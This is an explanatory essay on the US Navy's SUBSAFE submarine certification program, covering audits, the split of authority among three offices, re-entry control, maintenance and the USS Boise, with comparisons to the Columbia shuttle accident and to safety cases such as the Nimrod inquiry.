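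Once the two sides agree on the scope, the sponsor turns it into a checklist called a Pre-Survey Outline Booklet. The checklist lists the evidence needed for each item in the scope, such as design calculations, proof tests or documents showing where the material came from. The sponsor collects the documents, indexes them to the checklist and submits them. The authority reviews them and reports any gaps so the sponsor can correct them before a survey team inspects the craft.

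The last test is a dive to the limits for which the sponsor wants certification, and the authority takes part. The authority issues the certificate only after the dive has succeeded and the sponsor has corrected any faults it revealed. For a submarine, by contrast, an official must certify the boat for sea trials before it dives and review it again afterward.

The sponsor has more influence here than a shipyard has under SUBSAFE. It drafts the scope and the checklist and pays the authority's costs. The manual encourages frequent negotiation to find a "realistic balance" between certification and the sponsor's wish to save time and money, while Sullivan described SUBSAFE's requirements as non-negotiable. Negotiation makes sense for unusual craft, where the authority has to learn from the sponsor how the craft works, but it also lets a sponsor leave out something inconvenient. To guard against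 this, the manual requires the sponsor to justify the limits of the scope, and the authority may examine parts of the craft outside it.

A new craft that exactly duplicates a certified one may need only a survey and an audit of its quality-control and test records, because the design evidence already exists. Its depth limits, temperatures and period of use must all match those of the certified craft. If the authority learns of a serious hazard that nobody had identified before, it reevaluates every design for that hazard, including those it has already certified.

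The Navy still separates the sponsor from the certifier. According to NAVSEA's *00C4 Certification*, a division under the Supervisor of Salvage and Diving has been the lead certification authority for Navy diving since 1969. It has three engineers and three technicians who have all been Navy master divers. NAVSEA calls their work a third-party review, although the division is part of the Navy. The division publishes the current certification manual and still issues outline booklets. Its staff review calculations and hazard analyses during design, check procedures and records during construction, and inspect certified systems periodically and whenever someone changes them.

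## Who grants the certificate, and who checks them?

For small submersibles, a single Navy authority agrees with the sponsor on what evidence it needs and then decides whether the craft passes. For submarines, the Navy splits these powers among three offices at NAVSEA headquarters, so that the person trying to get a boat finished can't also decide how safe it has to be.

### The three-legged stool

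The program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office (the safety office) runs SUBSAFE and enforces compliance. According to Leveson, this arrangement is informally called the "three-legged stool".

A program manager may choose only among options the technical authority has approved. Suppose a seawater valve will arrive eight months late, and another supplier has a similar one in stock. If the technical authority has approved both, the manager can switch. Otherwise the manager can wait, pay the first supplier to hurry, or ask for an exception, but can't decide that the second valve is good enough. The safety office checks that the valve in the boat is one the technical authority accepted.

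When NASA staff studied the program in 2002, managers could adapt a SUBSAFE requirement for a particular boat only if both of the other offices agreed. The technical authority had let some shipyards settle minor departures themselves, within written limits, partly because NAVSEA was shrinking.

The safety office's engineers may challenge the technical authority as well as the program manager. Elsewhere in her book, Leveson advises against putting safety in a quality assurance group, because people then expect safety to consist of checking finished work. SUBSAFE largely avoids this problem because the technical authority writes safety into the requirements before the safety office checks whether a yard met them.

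Leveson says that when a program manager complains that the requirements will delay a boat, the requirements prevail. She adds that the structure works only because top management supports it. An admiral who regularly sided with program managers could leave all three offices in place and still defeat their purpose.

### Who signs, and who can refuse

In 2003, the Program Executive Officer for Submarines certified new boats, and the Deputy Commander for Undersea Warfare certified boats that had finished a major overhaul. The program manager presented the certification package in person and attested that the boat was fit for sea trials. According to Sullivan, representatives of the technical authority and the safety office had to be present and agree with that statement. The certifying official then had to confirm that everyone agreed, and discuss and resolve any dissent, before approving the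 package.

Objections tend to get shorter and milder as they pass up a hierarchy, so it helps to have the other two offices present, where the official can ask them directly what worries them. But a welder's objection still has to reach one of those representatives first. Sullivan also gave no example of an office using its power to stop a certification.

After an overhaul, even more people can refuse approval. The crew first runs the boat at the pier as if at sea, which the Navy calls a fast cruise. NASA's team counted seven parties that had to agree before it could begin, including the crew, the squadron and the shipyard. But the Thresher's captain had also agreed with the yard that its work was satisfactory. Seven approvals based on the same bad records are not much better than one, so the Navy audits the records.

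### Auditing a boat and auditing a shipyard

A certification audit covers one submarine. The yard audits its own work first, and after an overhaul it must have completed 95 percent of its files on SUBSAFE work before it can ask for NAVSEA's team. The team checks a broad sample of records, then picks at least three critical components and investigates each in depth. For a valve, the auditors might ask who installed it, where that person's training records are, who witnessed the pressure test, and which batch of metal the valve came from. They record each fault on a card, and the yard must resolve certain faults before the fast cruise.

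An audit by sample, like the ultrasound tests on the Thresher, is much better at finding bad habits than at finding a single bad part. The inspectors who examined every joint during the work were far more likely to catch a bad one, which may be why the Navy concluded that it could not "audit in" compliance afterward.

NAVSEA does not conduct certification audits of overhauls shorter than six months. The yard's own quality staff and the fleet command that operates the boat both audit the work.

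NAVSEA uses a functional audit to examine how well the yard does this. The audit covers an organization's policies, procedures and practices. According to Lloyd, auditors review management, technical work, work in progress, material control, quality assurance, and the control of work on certified systems. They read files and also watch people at work. While a certification audit might find that one worker lacked a valid qualification, a functional audit could find that the yard had no reliable way of noticing when qualifications expired, a fault that would affect every boat there.

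According to Leveson, a typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, about 80 percent from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from NAVSEA headquarters. The peers from other facilities know the work well enough to recognize a poor shortcut, and they can take good ideas back with them. They may also have a reason to be lenient, since their own facilities will be audited in turn. The headquarters members partly guard against that.

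The ground rules favor the organization under audit in some ways. Auditors start by assuming that it complies with the requirements, and they must base each finding on a clear violation or label it an "operational improvement". As they find problems, they discuss them with the facility, which is expected to help make the audit report accurate. The aim is to make submarines safer, and the auditors do not assess individuals or assign blame.

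Auditors presume that a yard has complied, but the yard still has to produce its records because its word is not enough. The presumption requires auditors to identify the rule that somebody broke, so they can't fail a yard for doing a job differently from how they would do it. The disadvantage is that an auditor who notices a danger that no requirement covers can only recommend an improvement, and has to persuade the technical authority to change the requirement.

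Every two years, people from the shipyards and other field organizations also audit the work of NAVSEA headquarters, which has to correct the faults they find. The Navy introduced these audits only after discovering that SUBSAFE had deteriorated.

### Complacency in the 1980s

In 1984, twenty-one years after the Thresher sank, NAVSEA ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE to see whether people were still following it with enough discipline. In September 1985, NAVSEA made the safety office an independent organization. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a senior group to review the program at submarine facilities. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

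According to Sullivan, the reviews found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements, and were lax about tracking how submarines were configured. In 1963 the court of inquiry had criticized Portsmouth for treating specifications as goals, and the same attitude returned despite SUBSAFE's written rules, its audits and the memory of 129 deaths.

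Until 1986 the Navy audited only individual boats. Leveson reports that people had come to assume that once a boat had passed an audit, a follow-up would find nothing. The Navy also decided that these audits were not rigorous or complete enough. It added regular audits of facilities and headquarters and began revising the SUBSAFE manual. It also concluded that the office checking compliance must have equal standing with the program managers and the technical authority, because an office that ranks below the people it audits is easy to overrule.

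These dates make it hard to credit the program's record to the three-way separation. No SUBSAFE-certified submarine sank between 1963 and 1985, before the safety office existed in its later form. The separation may have helped prevent a later loss, but the earlier record must have had other causes, possibly including luck.

### How NASA reversed the burden of proof

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. At launch, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. NASA had a safety office and a formal certificate of flight readiness, and its officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble.

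According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers assessing the foam strike asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer model designed for debris about one four-hundredth the size of this piece. They could not prove that the shuttle was in danger, partly because they lacked the images, and managers continued to treat the strike as a maintenance problem. The board wrote that operations must be proved safe, and that "NASA inverted this burden of proof".

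Under SUBSAFE, a missing inspection is a reason not to certify the submarine, whereas in the shuttle program, the missing images weakened the case of the engineers who had asked for them.

The comparison is not quite fair to the managers, because a submarine without a certificate can stay at the pier, while the Columbia was already in orbit and had to come down eventually. A closer parallel is the decision to keep launching shuttles after foam struck a booster rocket a few months before the Columbia's last flight. Managers cleared the next launch without a convincing explanation of why the foam had come loose. That flight went well, and nobody raised the problem at the Columbia's own readiness review. During the Columbia's last flight, the head of the mission management team looked up the earlier rationale for launching and called it "lousy" in an email. Managers had accepted that rationale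 until then, much as the Navy had accepted forty safe dives as sufficient evidence that the Thresher's joints were sound.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that managers' desire to finish a section of the International Space Station on time encouraged them to keep flying. The shuttle program controlled its own technical requirements and waivers, and it paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. One division chief in Houston held four roles across the program, the space center and headquarters, and so had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

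NASA had also waived many requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77 percent) had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA granted so many partly because spacecraft are hard to build and it could not redesign or replace some components. The Navy can insist on its requirements partly because shipyards can meet them.

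Little of the engineers' dissent reached the mission's senior managers. The engineers' first briefing on the damage, already shortened, took 40 minutes, but it was a three-minute item by the time it reached those managers. Worried emails from other engineers never reached them.

### What the board took from the Navy

NASA's own team had already noticed much of this. On 20 December 2002, six weeks before the accident, the team suggested that NASA consider a separately funded organization to check compliance, modeled on the Navy's safety office. It thought a central technical authority might not be practical for NASA, and said its suggestions did not imply that NASA's safety processes were inadequate.

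The board went further, calling for an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers, as well as an independent safety organization, according to an executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal quoted a board member, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." SpaceNews reported that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, warned a congressional hearing that October against relying on top managers to step in once cost and schedule pressures returned. He wanted a standing process for raising problems. NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, also studied the accident and listed "proving operations are safe" among its lessons.

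The board's praise for SUBSAFE is useful but limited evidence. Two of the board's members, Gehman and Turcotte, were Navy admirals. Submarines also differ from shuttles in ways unrelated to who certifies them. Their designs evolve gradually from earlier classes, weight matters less, and a crew has more chance to recover from a failure. Although the board could explain how NASA's structure had stifled doubts about the Columbia, it could not show how much safer the Navy's structure makes a submarine.

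The board also admired Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and divides authority differently. It sets the technical requirements for reactors, checks compliance and manages the reactor work itself. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, so a good safety record does not seem to require three separate offices. In both Navy programs, however, the people who set safety requirements do not answer to the manager responsible for delivering the ship.

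### Three offices in one Navy

All three SUBSAFE offices belong to the Navy, which wants its submarines at sea, so their independence is open to question. Formally, the managers of new boats and the safety office report through separate chains that meet only at the Secretary of the Navy. But in late 2002 one admiral, Phil Davis, was both the executive in charge of new submarines and the head of the directorate that contained the safety office. The managers of boats already in service also reported to that directorate. NASA's team still judged the safety office independent of them.

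The best reply is that people can work for the same employer without being under the same schedule pressure. An engineer in the technical authority gets no credit for delivering a boat early, and may have to answer for approving a bad exception. Most auditors come from other facilities, including private ones, and many of the program's designers and managers go to sea in the boats themselves. The Navy has also let in some outsiders. NASA (2003) announced in December an agreement under which it and NAVSEA would take part in each other's engineering investigations.

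None of this protects the program from an order by somebody senior to all three offices. In 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations allowed a shortened overhaul of the submarine Scorpion and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections, because the Navy wanted the boat back in service. The Scorpion sank the next year and had never been certified, although SUBSAFE probably would not have prevented the sinking.

An outside certifier would be harder to overrule. The Columbia board considered the Aerospace Corporation, a separate organization that checks launches for the US Air Force, free of cost and schedule pressure. The board reported that 2.9 percent of the launches Aerospace verified failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches, though differences between the rockets and their payloads could account for some of that gap. This kind of independence takes a lot of expertise. Aerospace had about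 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it didn't have to rely on the launch contractor's analysis.

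## How is a certificate kept valid for the life of the boat?

A submarine begins to differ from its certification records as soon as it goes to sea. Repeated deep dives can make a small crack grow. Even at the pier, rubber seals harden and seawater corrodes metal. When a mechanic takes apart a leaking valve and reassembles it, the joint is new, but the pressure test on file was done on the old one. A modification such as heavier equipment can invalidate the design calculations, much as an update to an AI model can make earlier test results obsolete.

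The old records still accurately describe what people did and measured then, but someone deciding whether to dive ten years later also needs to know what has happened since. The Navy uses re-entry control to track work inside the certification boundary, and periodic inspections to catch deterioration that happens even when no one works on the boat.

### Re-entry control

Re-entry control is the procedure for recording and recertifying any work done inside the boundary after the first certificate. Sullivan called it the backbone of keeping a boat certified. The Joint Fleet Maintenance Manual applies it to boats in service. The manual's June 2025 edition was still in force in April 2026, when NAVSEA's *JFMM ACN 02-26* (2026) amended a chapter on shore modernization. NAVSEA devotes a separate volume to maintenance during deployments, because a valve can start to leak far from a shipyard.

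Suppose a seawater valve drips at its bolted joint with the next pipe six years after delivery. Before anyone loosens a bolt, a planner finds the valve in the boundary books and opens a re-entry record that identifies the boat, the system and the exact joint. The record has to come first because a reassembled joint can look just like one that nobody disturbed. If the mechanic must remove another seawater pipe to reach the valve, the record has to cover that pipe too, even though nothing was wrong with it.

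The planner next writes down the work and the standard it must meet. Here that might be a new gasket of a specified material, fitted to a specified drawing, with the bolts tightened to a specified torque. Setting the standard in advance stops people from choosing one afterward that fits the result.

According to Sullivan, the person who authorizes the work, the person who does it and the person who certifies it all have to sign. Each can vouch for something different. The mechanic knows which gasket went in, for example, while the person who authorized the job knows whether the crew had shut off the seawater first.

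The retest depends on what the mechanic disturbed. A new gasket doesn't change the strength of the valve, so it may be enough to bring the pipe up to working pressure and look for leaks. If the mechanic brazes in a new length of pipe, the yard also has to show that the new metal and the new joint are strong enough.

A reviewer closes the record after confirming that the signatures, material records and test results are all there. Until then the joint is uncertified, and the boat needs an approved exception to dive with it. At the end of the maintenance period, the organization responsible for the work reports continuity of certification, which means it has restored everything it disturbed to a certified condition, apart from any exceptions it lists. NAVSEA doesn't issue a new certificate for every repaired valve, so the existing certificate depends on an unbroken series of these reports.

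The procedure can fail if nobody realizes that a job needs a record. Suppose workers do 200 jobs a year inside the boundary for thirty years and overlook the requirement once in a thousand jobs. The boat would have about six undocumented repairs. An undocumented repair is harder to detect than a record lost during construction, because the construction checklist has an empty space where the lost record should be. An auditor might find the repair only by noticing, say, new bolts on a joint with no recorded work in ten years.

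### The Queenfish and periodic inspection

In 1969 the Navy considered a request to let the USS Queenfish, in service only since December 1966, go longer between overhauls. Whoever made the request presumably thought the submarine was in good condition, but tests gave surprisingly poor results. They showed that the Navy could not safely rely on a boat's age and original certificate to judge how quickly it was deteriorating, although tests of one submarine could not establish the rate for the others.

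The U.S. Navy created the Unrestricted Operation/Maintenance Requirement Card program. Each card describes an inspection or test that the boat must undergo at set intervals. An older edition of the Navy's maintenance manual applied the program to every SUBSAFE-certified submarine and required it for continued operation down to test depth. The crew does some of the inspections and a repair facility does others.

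An inspection interval has to be shorter than the time in which a sound part can become unsafe. The designers of the seawater pipe described earlier allowed for its wall to thin to 0.125 inches. If an inspector measures 0.145 inches and the pipe loses 0.005 inches a year, it will reach the limit in four years, so inspecting it every two years would be reasonable. But if the pipe is corroding three times as fast, it will reach the limit in sixteen months, before the next inspection. The schedule therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the corrosion rate, and engineers can correct that estimate as measurements come in. Poor results like those from the Queenfish are a sign that some of the estimates were too optimistic.

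SUBMEPP, a NAVSEA office that plans submarine maintenance, manages the due dates. According to NAVSEA training notes, SUBMEPP counts them from the month after delivery for a new boat.

The due dates can affect whether a boat sails. NAVSEA's *Format for Submarine QA Pre-Underway Checklist*, a form from an earlier edition of the manual, calls for a review between 48 and 24 hours before departure. The crew has to confirm that no inspection will come due before the boat's next scheduled period in port. The crew also reviews the schedule with the command above it and checks that it has the latest set of cards. The form makes one exception, for the rise blow, a test in which the crew blows the ballast tanks to bring the boat up. The exception is sensible because the crew can't do this test at the pier, but it means a boat may go to sea with a test of its emergency recovery coming due.

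A crew can also request a longer interval, and the older manual includes a standard format for doing so. Longer postponements need approval from higher up. Under a U.S. Navy instruction archived in 2013, NAVSEA's undersea warfare directorate approves extensions to the time between major maintenance periods. The office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, approves extensions to a submarine's total service life. This keeps the decision away from the crew and its immediate commanders, who may badly want one more deployment, but not from everyone who wants more submarines at sea.

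### Diving with a known defect

When an inspector finds a part that no longer meets its requirements and nobody can replace it before the boat has to sail, the boat needs an approved exception, which the Navy calls a departure from specification. NAVSEA's technical authority decides on major departures, such as a defect that weakens a pipe, and people closer to the boat may approve minor ones.

A departure can be permanent if the engineers conclude that the part will serve as it is for the rest of its life. A temporary departure expires on a set date or at a set event, such as the boat's next dry-docking, and someone must then repair the part or justify another approval.

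The approval may also restrict how deep the boat can go. Suppose the wall of the seawater pipe has thinned to 0.100 inches. At 1,000 feet the stress would be 4,450 pounds per square inch, compared with the 3,560 that its designers accepted. Because stress rises with depth and falls with thickness, the greatest depth that keeps the pipe within its original limit is

*d* = 1,000 × *t*/0.125,

where *d* is in feet and *t* is the thickness of the wall in inches. For this pipe, *d* is 800 feet. If the pipe loses another 0.005 inches over the next year, the figure falls to 760 feet, so an approval based on today's measurement shouldn't last indefinitely. The commanders of the Atlantic and Pacific submarine forces issue a notice on operating restrictions and authorized depths, which the older U.S. Navy manual lists among its references.

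A depth restriction works well for a thin pipe because an engineer can calculate its effect. It is much less useful if the yard doesn't know what the pipe is made of, because then nobody can say what depth would be safe.

Several departures may also be more dangerous together than any one alone. One engineer might accept a small leak because the drain pump can handle it, while another accepts a weak drain pump because the boat has no leaks. Each decision is reasonable, but a boat with both defects could be unsafe. Anyone approving a new departure therefore has to know which others are open. Expiry dates help by forcing people to review old departures, which NASA often failed to do with its shuttle waivers.

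### Telling headquarters within a day

Some problems affect a part nobody meant to work on, so no re-entry record captures them. Others affect more than one boat. An organization that discovers a significant SUBSAFE problem must report it to NAVSEA headquarters within 24 hours.

Prompt reporting matters mainly because other submarines may have the same defect. If a yard finds that a batch of 400 pipe fittings is made of the wrong alloy, some may already be in boats at sea, and the yard may not know where they all went. Headquarters can trace the batch through the material records and restrict or recall the affected boats before they next dive deep. A prompt report also lets investigators talk to people who still remember what they did, and leaves local managers less time to persuade themselves that the problem is minor.

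A 24-hour report would have helped when the Thresher's yard overpressurized a water tank a month before the boat sailed. It would have given engineers outside the yard time to ask for the stress calculation that nobody did until after the sinking. The calculation would have cleared the pipes for use and given the crew a better reason to rely on them.

A day is usually too short to find the cause of a problem, so the first report may be incomplete or wrong, and a proper investigation has to follow. Reporting also depends on someone at the yard recognizing that the problem is significant, and a manager who sincerely thinks a bent pipe is trivial won't report it.

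### What the old records are for

The Navy keeps a boat's construction records for as long as the boat is in service. When the boat is repaired, the Navy adds the re-entry records, new test results and approved departures. An attack submarine can serve for more than thirty years, so people who had no part in the work may use its records decades later.

Old records let an engineer tell whether a defect is getting worse or was always there. Suppose an inspector X-rays a hull weld after 25 years and sees a faint line. If the film from construction shows the same line at the same size, the weld has survived 25 years of diving with it, and the yard may be able to leave the weld alone. If the original film shows no line, the new one may be a growing crack. Without the old film, the yard might have to cut out a good weld to be safe, or might leave a bad one in place.

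Past measurements also help the Navy decide whether it can safely extend a boat's maintenance interval or service life. The Navy can compare a pipe's current wall thickness with measurements going back to construction to estimate how fast the wall is thinning and roughly when the pipe will need replacing. That date is an extrapolation, and a change in how the boat operates could make it wrong.

### USS Boise

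The USS Boise, an attack submarine commissioned in 1992, completed its last deployment in 2015. It was due for an overhaul at Norfolk Naval Shipyard in the 2016 fiscal year, but Breaking Defense reported that the yard's maintenance backlog prevented it. According to Army Recognition's *US Navy drops USS Boise*, the boat lost its SUBSAFE certification in 2017 and could no longer submerge, so it could not deploy.

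The Navy didn't award the contract for the overhaul until 2024. It agreed to pay Newport News Shipbuilding, a private yard, $1.2 billion for work due to end in 2029. By then the Boise would have been 37 years old, four years past the nominal design life of its class, and would have gone fourteen years without a deployment.

The overhaul never got that far. On 10 April 2026 the Navy announced that it would retire the boat and move the money and workers to new submarines and the rest of the fleet (U.S. Navy, *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)*, 2026). Talcott (2026) reported in *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up* that the Navy had spent almost $800 million with only 22 percent of the overhaul done. At that rate, the whole overhaul would have cost about $3.6 billion. That is probably too high, since a yard buys many parts and does much of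 its planning early, but the original price no longer looked realistic. According to Army Recognition, the boat would have completed 3 missions after the overhaul, compared with 15 for a Virginia-class submarine.

Other submarines have also waited for maintenance. Williams (2026), in *Some Navy subs are waiting years for shipyard work*, reported a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that attack submarines had spent 41 ship-years idle in the past decade. Werner (2026), in *U.S. Navy Spent $3.4 Billion On Idled Submarines*, reported that the Navy spent $3.4 billion over the same period on submarines waiting for maintenance. If the two figures cover the same boats, each idle year cost about $83 million. Not all of those boats had lost their certificates, so lapsed certification accounts for only part of the cost.

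The shortage of shipyard space is mostly to blame, even for the Boise. The certification rule did keep the submarine from diving because its overhaul was late, but the lapse in certification doesn't show that anything in particular was wrong with the boat. It may well have been able to dive safely for another year or two. But the Queenfish had also seemed fit for a longer cycle until somebody tested it. The Navy had let the Scorpion sail without its SUBSAFE inspections, but it kept the Boise from diving for nine years and then gave it up. The Navy may have felt less pressure to send out one aging submarine in 2017 than it did at the height of the Cold War.

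## How much engineering judgment remains?

Under SUBSAFE, a submarine is certified on evidence that it meets the requirements, but someone has to use judgment to set those requirements. When the USS Boise missed its overhaul deadline, an engineer who thought it could dive safely for another year could not have certified it on that opinion. But the deadline also came from engineers, who had estimated how long a submarine can go between overhauls.

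### Where judgment survives

The first decision is where to draw the certification boundary. A pipe full of seawater obviously belongs inside it. The power cable to a drain pump is harder to place, because the boat needs the pump only if something else has already failed. An engineer has to decide how far to follow such dependencies, because measuring the cable can't answer that question.

The requirements themselves come largely from experience, including accidents. According to Leveson, the Navy responded to the loss of the Thresher by fitting levers that let the crew close seawater valves from a central panel. The accident showed that crews needed a faster way to stop a leak, but engineers still had to decide which valves to connect and how quickly they should close. These decisions can be revised. Directors from all the SUBSAFE facilities meet twice a year to discuss common problems,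 and their meetings often lead to changes in the program.

Somebody also has to choose the tests and pass marks. Suppose engineers decide that a brazed joint needs alloy over at least 40 percent of its surface, and that ultrasound readings scatter around the true figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If they set the pass mark at 40, a joint right at the limit will pass half the time, and one slightly below it nearly as often. To cut that chance to about 5 percent, they must raise the mark to

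40 + 1.645 × 5 ≈ 48.

The yard will then reject about a third of the joints whose true figure is 50 percent, even though those joints are good. Ultrasound readings can't determine whether a 5 percent risk is small enough, or how much good work is worth scrapping to achieve it.

Exceptions depend on judgment most openly. The part has failed to meet a requirement, and an engineer in the technical authority accepts it anyway.

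The wording of a standard can leave room for judgment too. The Naval Material Command's 1973 manual for small submersibles calls for recorded proof that a craft was built and tested according to "acceptable engineering principles", and for procedures that keep people safe in any "credible" emergency. Two competent engineers could disagree about which emergencies are credible. Elsewhere the manual turns judgment into a rule. One appendix has a chart of minimum distances between a spherical hull and sealed, hollow items that could implode under pressure. Someone had to work out what distances were safe, but later designers can simply measure the distance and compare it with the chart.

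### Meeting a requirement that is wrong

The main limit of compliance records is that they show only that a yard met a requirement, not that the requirement was right. The specification for the Thresher's ballast system, for example, was unsound.

A bad requirement is easier to notice if someone has written down the reason for it. Kelly's lecture slides, *Safety Cases* (2011), list the lack of recorded reasons for prescriptive rules as one motive for using safety cases instead. An engineer designing a deeper-diving boat can't tell whether an old pass mark for brazed joints still makes sense without knowing why it was set. SUBSAFE may have less of this problem than most programs, since Leveson credits part of its success to documents that record why people do things as well as what they do.

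People can also concentrate on whichever requirements are easiest to document. The foreword to the 1973 manual attributed this to the old name, "material certification". It did not mention false records, and every chemical analysis could have been accurate while reviewers neglected the design, the fabrication and the proof tests. This is an easy mistake to make because a clerk can compare two batch numbers in a minute, but seeing that two sound components will interfere with each other requires understanding the whole craft. The command also defined system certification to include the procedures for operating and maintaining the craft, which no analysis of the metal would cover.

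### Why SUBSAFE leaves out probabilities

SUBSAFE excludes probabilistic risk assessment because an inspector usually cannot verify the result. Leveson also objects that analysts often treat failures as independent when they are connected. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation when gas escaped. Leveson traces these outages to engineering and management decisions with common causes. An analyst who treated them as independent would have dismissed the combination as too unlikely to consider.

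She also describes a US Air Force system with two relief valves, in which the operator was supposed to open the second if the first stayed shut. A light appeared to show that the first valve had opened, but the designers had wired it to show only that power had reached the valve. When the first valve stayed shut, the light came on anyway, so the operator did not open the second, and the system exploded. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had not considered the wiring.

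Suppose each valve fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, the valves fail together once in a million uses. With the misleading light, the operator never opens the backup, so the system fails whenever the first valve does, a thousand times more often.

The story is also a problem for certification by compliance. An inspector could have pressed the button, seen the light come on and signed an accurate record of a successful test. The test would have exposed the fault only if someone had thought to require checking the light against the valve's actual position.

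Testing is rarely a practical way to verify a very low probability. Sandom (2011), in *Safety Assurance*, gives the example of the lowest safety level in an international standard for electronic systems, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is

*P* = *e*^(−*λt*).

A system exactly at the limit would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, without a failure. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the test would have to last about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Testers could run many copies at once, but a navy does not have dozens of identical submarines to spare. Analysts therefore rely on experts' estimates, and the probabilities they calculate are partly opinion. If SUBSAFE accepted such numbers as evidence, it would be relying on the engineering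 judgment it was set up to exclude.

The best reason for using probabilities anyway is that money is limited. A yard that can afford to fix only one of two weaknesses needs some idea of which is more dangerous, and a list of unmet requirements doesn't provide it. In *Product assurance in the submarine supply chain*, James, Coles and Palmer of Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, argue that navies should quantify risk during design so that a submarine can be both safe and affordable.

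Another argument is that some systems are too complex for a regulator to understand in detail. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Leveson (2014) recalled a European regulator who gave this reason for relying on probabilistic assessments. She asked how he could tell whether the results were even reasonable if he didn't understand the designs, and by her account he had no answer.

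Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) suggest a more modest role for probabilities. They calculate probabilities only for arguments that are already logically sound, mainly to weigh the remaining doubts or to decide how much effort a less critical system deserves. The Navy could similarly use estimates to choose its requirements without letting a shipyard submit an estimate in place of a missing pressure test.

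### Arguing for safety

A safety case is meant to deal with the possibility that the requirements are wrong. British regulators came to favor safety cases after a government committee examined workplace safety in the 1970s. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the committee found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date when they took effect or soon after.

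Under SUBSAFE, a yard shows that a seawater valve passed the test in the manual. In a safety case, the yard would start from the claim that the crew can stop any leak before the boat becomes too heavy to surface, then explain why this valve, tested at this pressure, is good enough to let them do that. A critic could accept every test result and still dispute the explanation. Tracy White, an engineer who worked under safety-case regulation, told Leveson that people from a certification background struggle with this step. They tend to write that a system is safe because they completed certain tasks, without saying why those tasks are sufficient.

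The drawback is that somebody then has to judge whether the argument is convincing. Researchers have tried to replace that judgment with a calculation: an analyst rates the confidence each piece of evidence deserves, and a formula combines the ratings. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods and found that nine of them gave implausible answers in some cases. Only two came with any empirical assessment from their inventors. A safety case therefore still requires a large judgment near the end, when the system may be finished and its owner impatient to use it.

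### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a long-range patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech by the lawyer who led the official inquiry. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser (*The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave, 2009).

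The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found it riddled with errors and said it had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which gave them little reason to look hard for hazards such as a hot pipe near a fuel leak. Senior naval officers had drawn much the same comfort from the Thresher's forty dives.

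Haddon-Cave (2017), speaking to the nuclear industry, called the result "paper safety". He complained that safety cases were too long, obscurely written, routinely outsourced and prepared with too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. He also criticized audits that checked only the process. The safety case had thus acquired the main weakness of compliance, since an auditor could confirm that the required document existed without asking whether its argument was true.

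The inquiry recommended calling such documents "risk cases". *The Nimrod Review*, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), says they should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The Navy had also changed a name in 1973 to redirect people's attention, though a new name can't do much by itself. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the inquiry's principles for a good risk case, which include keeping it succinct, light on documents and "home-grown", meaning the owner should not hand the job to outsiders. This need not conflict with SUBSAFE's vast files, because an engineer has to read a whole argument to judge it but needs to find only one pressure-test record at a time.

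### Leveson and her critics

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examined whether regulators should rely on safety cases at all. She had advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy for American offshore drilling. Her main objection, summarized in the 2014 email discussion, is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A person asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons that it is, and a reviewer is prone to the same bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

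Leveson also doubts that regulators could handle safety cases, because they would have to evaluate whatever kind of argument a company chose to make, which takes more expertise than checking a known set of procedures. By her figures, Britain has about one offshore inspector per oil rig, while the United States has about 60 for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She adds that nobody has shown that safety cases work better, and that some of the safest fields, including civil aviation and SUBSAFE, don't use them.

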